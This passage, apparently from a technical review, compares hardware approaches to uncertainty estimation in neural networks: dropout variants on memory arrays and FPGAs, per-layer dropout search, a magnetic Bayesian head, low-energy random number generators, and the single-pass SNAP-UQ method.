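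The larger figures equal the chip's power multiplied by the time for one prediction. If a chip processes many images at once, this overstates the energy for each. Depending on which figures are used, the saving over BYNQNet could be 117-fold or more than 60,000-fold, so neither number is good evidence about dropout. These FPGA designs also use 7-bit or 8-bit numbers and fully connected networks, while LeNet-5 here is a binary convolutional network.

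All the energy figures for the three variants come from simulations by Ahmed and colleagues. They simulated the memory array and random-bit generator with circuit software, took the areas and energies of the other parts from standard design tools, and added up the results. Measurements on a finished chip could differ, particularly for the converters that turn analog currents into numbers.

### Choosing a dropout type for each layer

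The Imperial College group independently tested coarse and fine dropout, but not scale or affine dropout. Their program chooses a dropout type for each of several positions in a network. ResNet-18 has 256 combinations, from four positions and four types, and training each one separately would take too long. The program therefore trains one shared set of weights, picking a random type for each position at every training step. It then tests combinations using these weights, keeps the best, and changes or mixes them to produce new candidates. The user decides how to weigh accuracy, ECE, entropy on random noise and running time.

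On CIFAR-10 with three passes, using the same type in all four positions gave:

| Dropout type | Accuracy | ECE | Entropy on noise | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single values | 90.6% | 5.8% | 0.77 | 18.4 ms |
| Square blocks | 91.3% | 5.9% | 0.89 | 18.7 ms |
| Whole feature maps | 91.2% | 7.4% | 0.99 | 15.4 ms |
| Masksembles | 91.3% | 3.6% | 0.63 | 15.4 ms |

The paper calls the third type Bernoulli dropout. *Algorithm and Hardware Co-Design for Efficient Complex-Valued Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same group, includes code for it that drops entire feature maps.

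Whole-map dropout was 16% faster than element-wise dropout and slightly more accurate, but it had the worst calibration. In the 2019 experiments on structured dropout, it was better calibrated than element-wise dropout. Those experiments averaged 30 passes and tuned the drop probability for each method, while here all the types share one set of weights and only three passes. Either difference could have changed the ranking.

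The table also shows that two popular measures of uncertainty can favor different methods. Whole-map dropout has the highest entropy on noise, which the search rewards, but also the highest calibration error, which it penalizes. Masksembles has the lowest values for both. Results on detecting noise images therefore cannot replace the missing calibration results for the three variants.

The best choice also changed with the network. The most accurate ResNet-18 reached 91.5% using block dropout, Masksembles, whole-map dropout and Masksembles again, in that order. For a VGG-11 trained on house numbers, dropping single values everywhere, rather than whole maps, gave the highest entropy. Mixed designs were the most accurate on all three networks tested, but on ResNet-18 the gain over the best uniform design was only 0.14 points.

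The 2026 follow-up suggests that removing some dropout layers altogether can help. Zhang, Chen and colleagues study networks for radar images, where every value has a real and an imaginary part. Dropout can act on either part or on both, so N positions have 3^N combinations. The results for satellite radar images of two cities include:

| City | Dropout layers | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
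| Chicago | 6 (all) | 79.91% | 1.06% |
| Chicago | 4 | 80.85% | 0.77% |
| Chicago | 3 | 81.84% | 1.38% |
| Houston | 12 (all) | 85.34% | 6.17% |
| Houston | 8 | 86.54% | 1.32% |

Accuracy and calibration both improved with four layers for Chicago and eight for Houston. Some of this advantage may be luck, because the search picked the best of 27 or 729 combinations. In a small LeNet-5, one dropout layer increased the use of logic circuits on the FPGA by about 10%, so leaving out a dropout layer also saves hardware.

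### A Bayesian head that needs no retraining

Quintino Palhares and colleagues move the randomness out of the network's weights and units into an add-on circuit called a Bayesian head. In their simulations, this circuit disturbs the weighted sums of all the hidden layers except the first and last.

Each column of the head is a chain of up to 16 magnetic devices, and random bits bypass some of them in each pass. The resistance of the remaining devices sets the speed of an oscillator, and a counter turns that speed into a number from 0 to 7. The circuit adds this number to the ordinary sum or subtracts it. By changing the bypass probability and the number of devices, a designer can make these numbers mostly small, mostly large or distributed roughly in a bell curve.

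Quintino Palhares and colleagues tried several distributions and kept the one whose accuracy and variance behaved most consistently on rotated images. They then tested the uncertainty on rotated images too, so the 34% gain in accuracy from rejecting uncertain inputs comes from a setting chosen for this kind of shift. The gain might be smaller for other disturbances, such as blur or a new camera.

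The figure of 454 femtojoules is roughly 25 times the energy of one operation, and an image requires many operations, so it is not the energy per image. The binary network's own memory arrays, whose partial sums the head disturbs, have 64 rows, so each output value of the example layer would combine 36 partial sums, and the whole layer would have about 1.2 million. At 19 microwatts and 15.9 nanoseconds per sum, disturbing all of them would take about 0.36 µJ per pass and 9 µJ for 25 passes. That is about 30 times the estimate for an entire VGG network with scale dropout, so a head that disturbs every partial sum is not an especially low-energy source of uncertainty.

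### Cheaper random numbers, or none

Recent low-energy generators weaken the case for saving random bits. *A 185 TOPS/W/mm2 Bayesian Inference Engine with 640 aJ Write-Free FeFET GRNG* (2026) describes a generator, built from ferroelectric transistors, that uses 640 attojoules (0.00064 pJ) per normally distributed random number. This is about 1/530 of the lower published figure for a magnetic bit. If a dropout bit took the same energy, SpinDrop's 1.47 million bits for ten passes through the example layer would need about 0.9 nJ, compared with 498 nJ at the lower magnetic figure. Sharing bits would still save area and wiring.

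Published speeds for random number generators need similar care. *Spintronic Bayesian Hardware Driven by Stochastic Magnetic Domain Wall Dynamics* (2025) describes a generator that produces normally distributed numbers by moving the boundary between two magnetic regions. The paper shows a calibration curve close to the ideal, which the papers on the three variants lack. But its speed comparison counts only the time to read a number after the boundary is in position. A design that often changes the distribution would also need time to move the boundary.

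Using many independent random numbers also allows each one to be imperfect. In *Analog Bayesian neural networks are insensitive to the shape of the weight distribution*, Patel, Xiao and colleagues (2025) trained networks with normally distributed weights, then replaced the distribution with others of the same mean and variance. One replacement followed the noise of a real magnetic device, and another had two separate peaks. In a network that estimates people's ages from photographs, the calibration curves stayed practically the same.

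The central limit theorem explains this, applied within a layer instead of across passes. A weighted sum adds many independent random contributions, so its distribution is close to normal whatever the distribution of each contribution. In the simplest experiment, the differences shrank as the layers became wider. Element-wise dropout and spatial dropout with 256 independent bits can both benefit from this effect. It doesn't occur when a single bit controls a whole layer, because every sum in that layer has just two possible values, so scale and affine dropout depend more on the exact size of the change that each bit makes.

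For the smallest devices, even perfect random numbers would not solve the problem of running the network many times. Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2025), in *SNAP-UQ*, estimate uncertainty on microcontrollers in a single pass without any random draws. At two or three points in the network, a small added layer predicts what the next layer's values will be, based on the previous layer. It gives each value a mean μᵢ and a standard deviation σᵢ. The device then compares the prediction with the actual values aᵢ:

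surprise = (1/d) Σᵢ ((aᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ)²,

where d is the number of values. If the prediction is 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5 and the actual value is 3, that value contributes 4 to the sum. An unfamiliar image tends to produce unusual changes from one layer to the next and hence a high total, even when the softmax output is confident.

SNAP-UQ adds a few tens of kilobytes and about 2% more multiplications. Lamaakal and colleagues report an AUROC of about 0.9 for detecting failures. Twenty passes with scale dropout would take about twenty times the computation of a single pass, no matter how few random bits they used. But SNAP-UQ detects unusual processing, while MC dropout measures disagreement between plausible networks. SNAP-UQ also needs a small set of labelled examples, including distorted or unfamiliar ones, to turn its measure of surprise into an uncertainty score.
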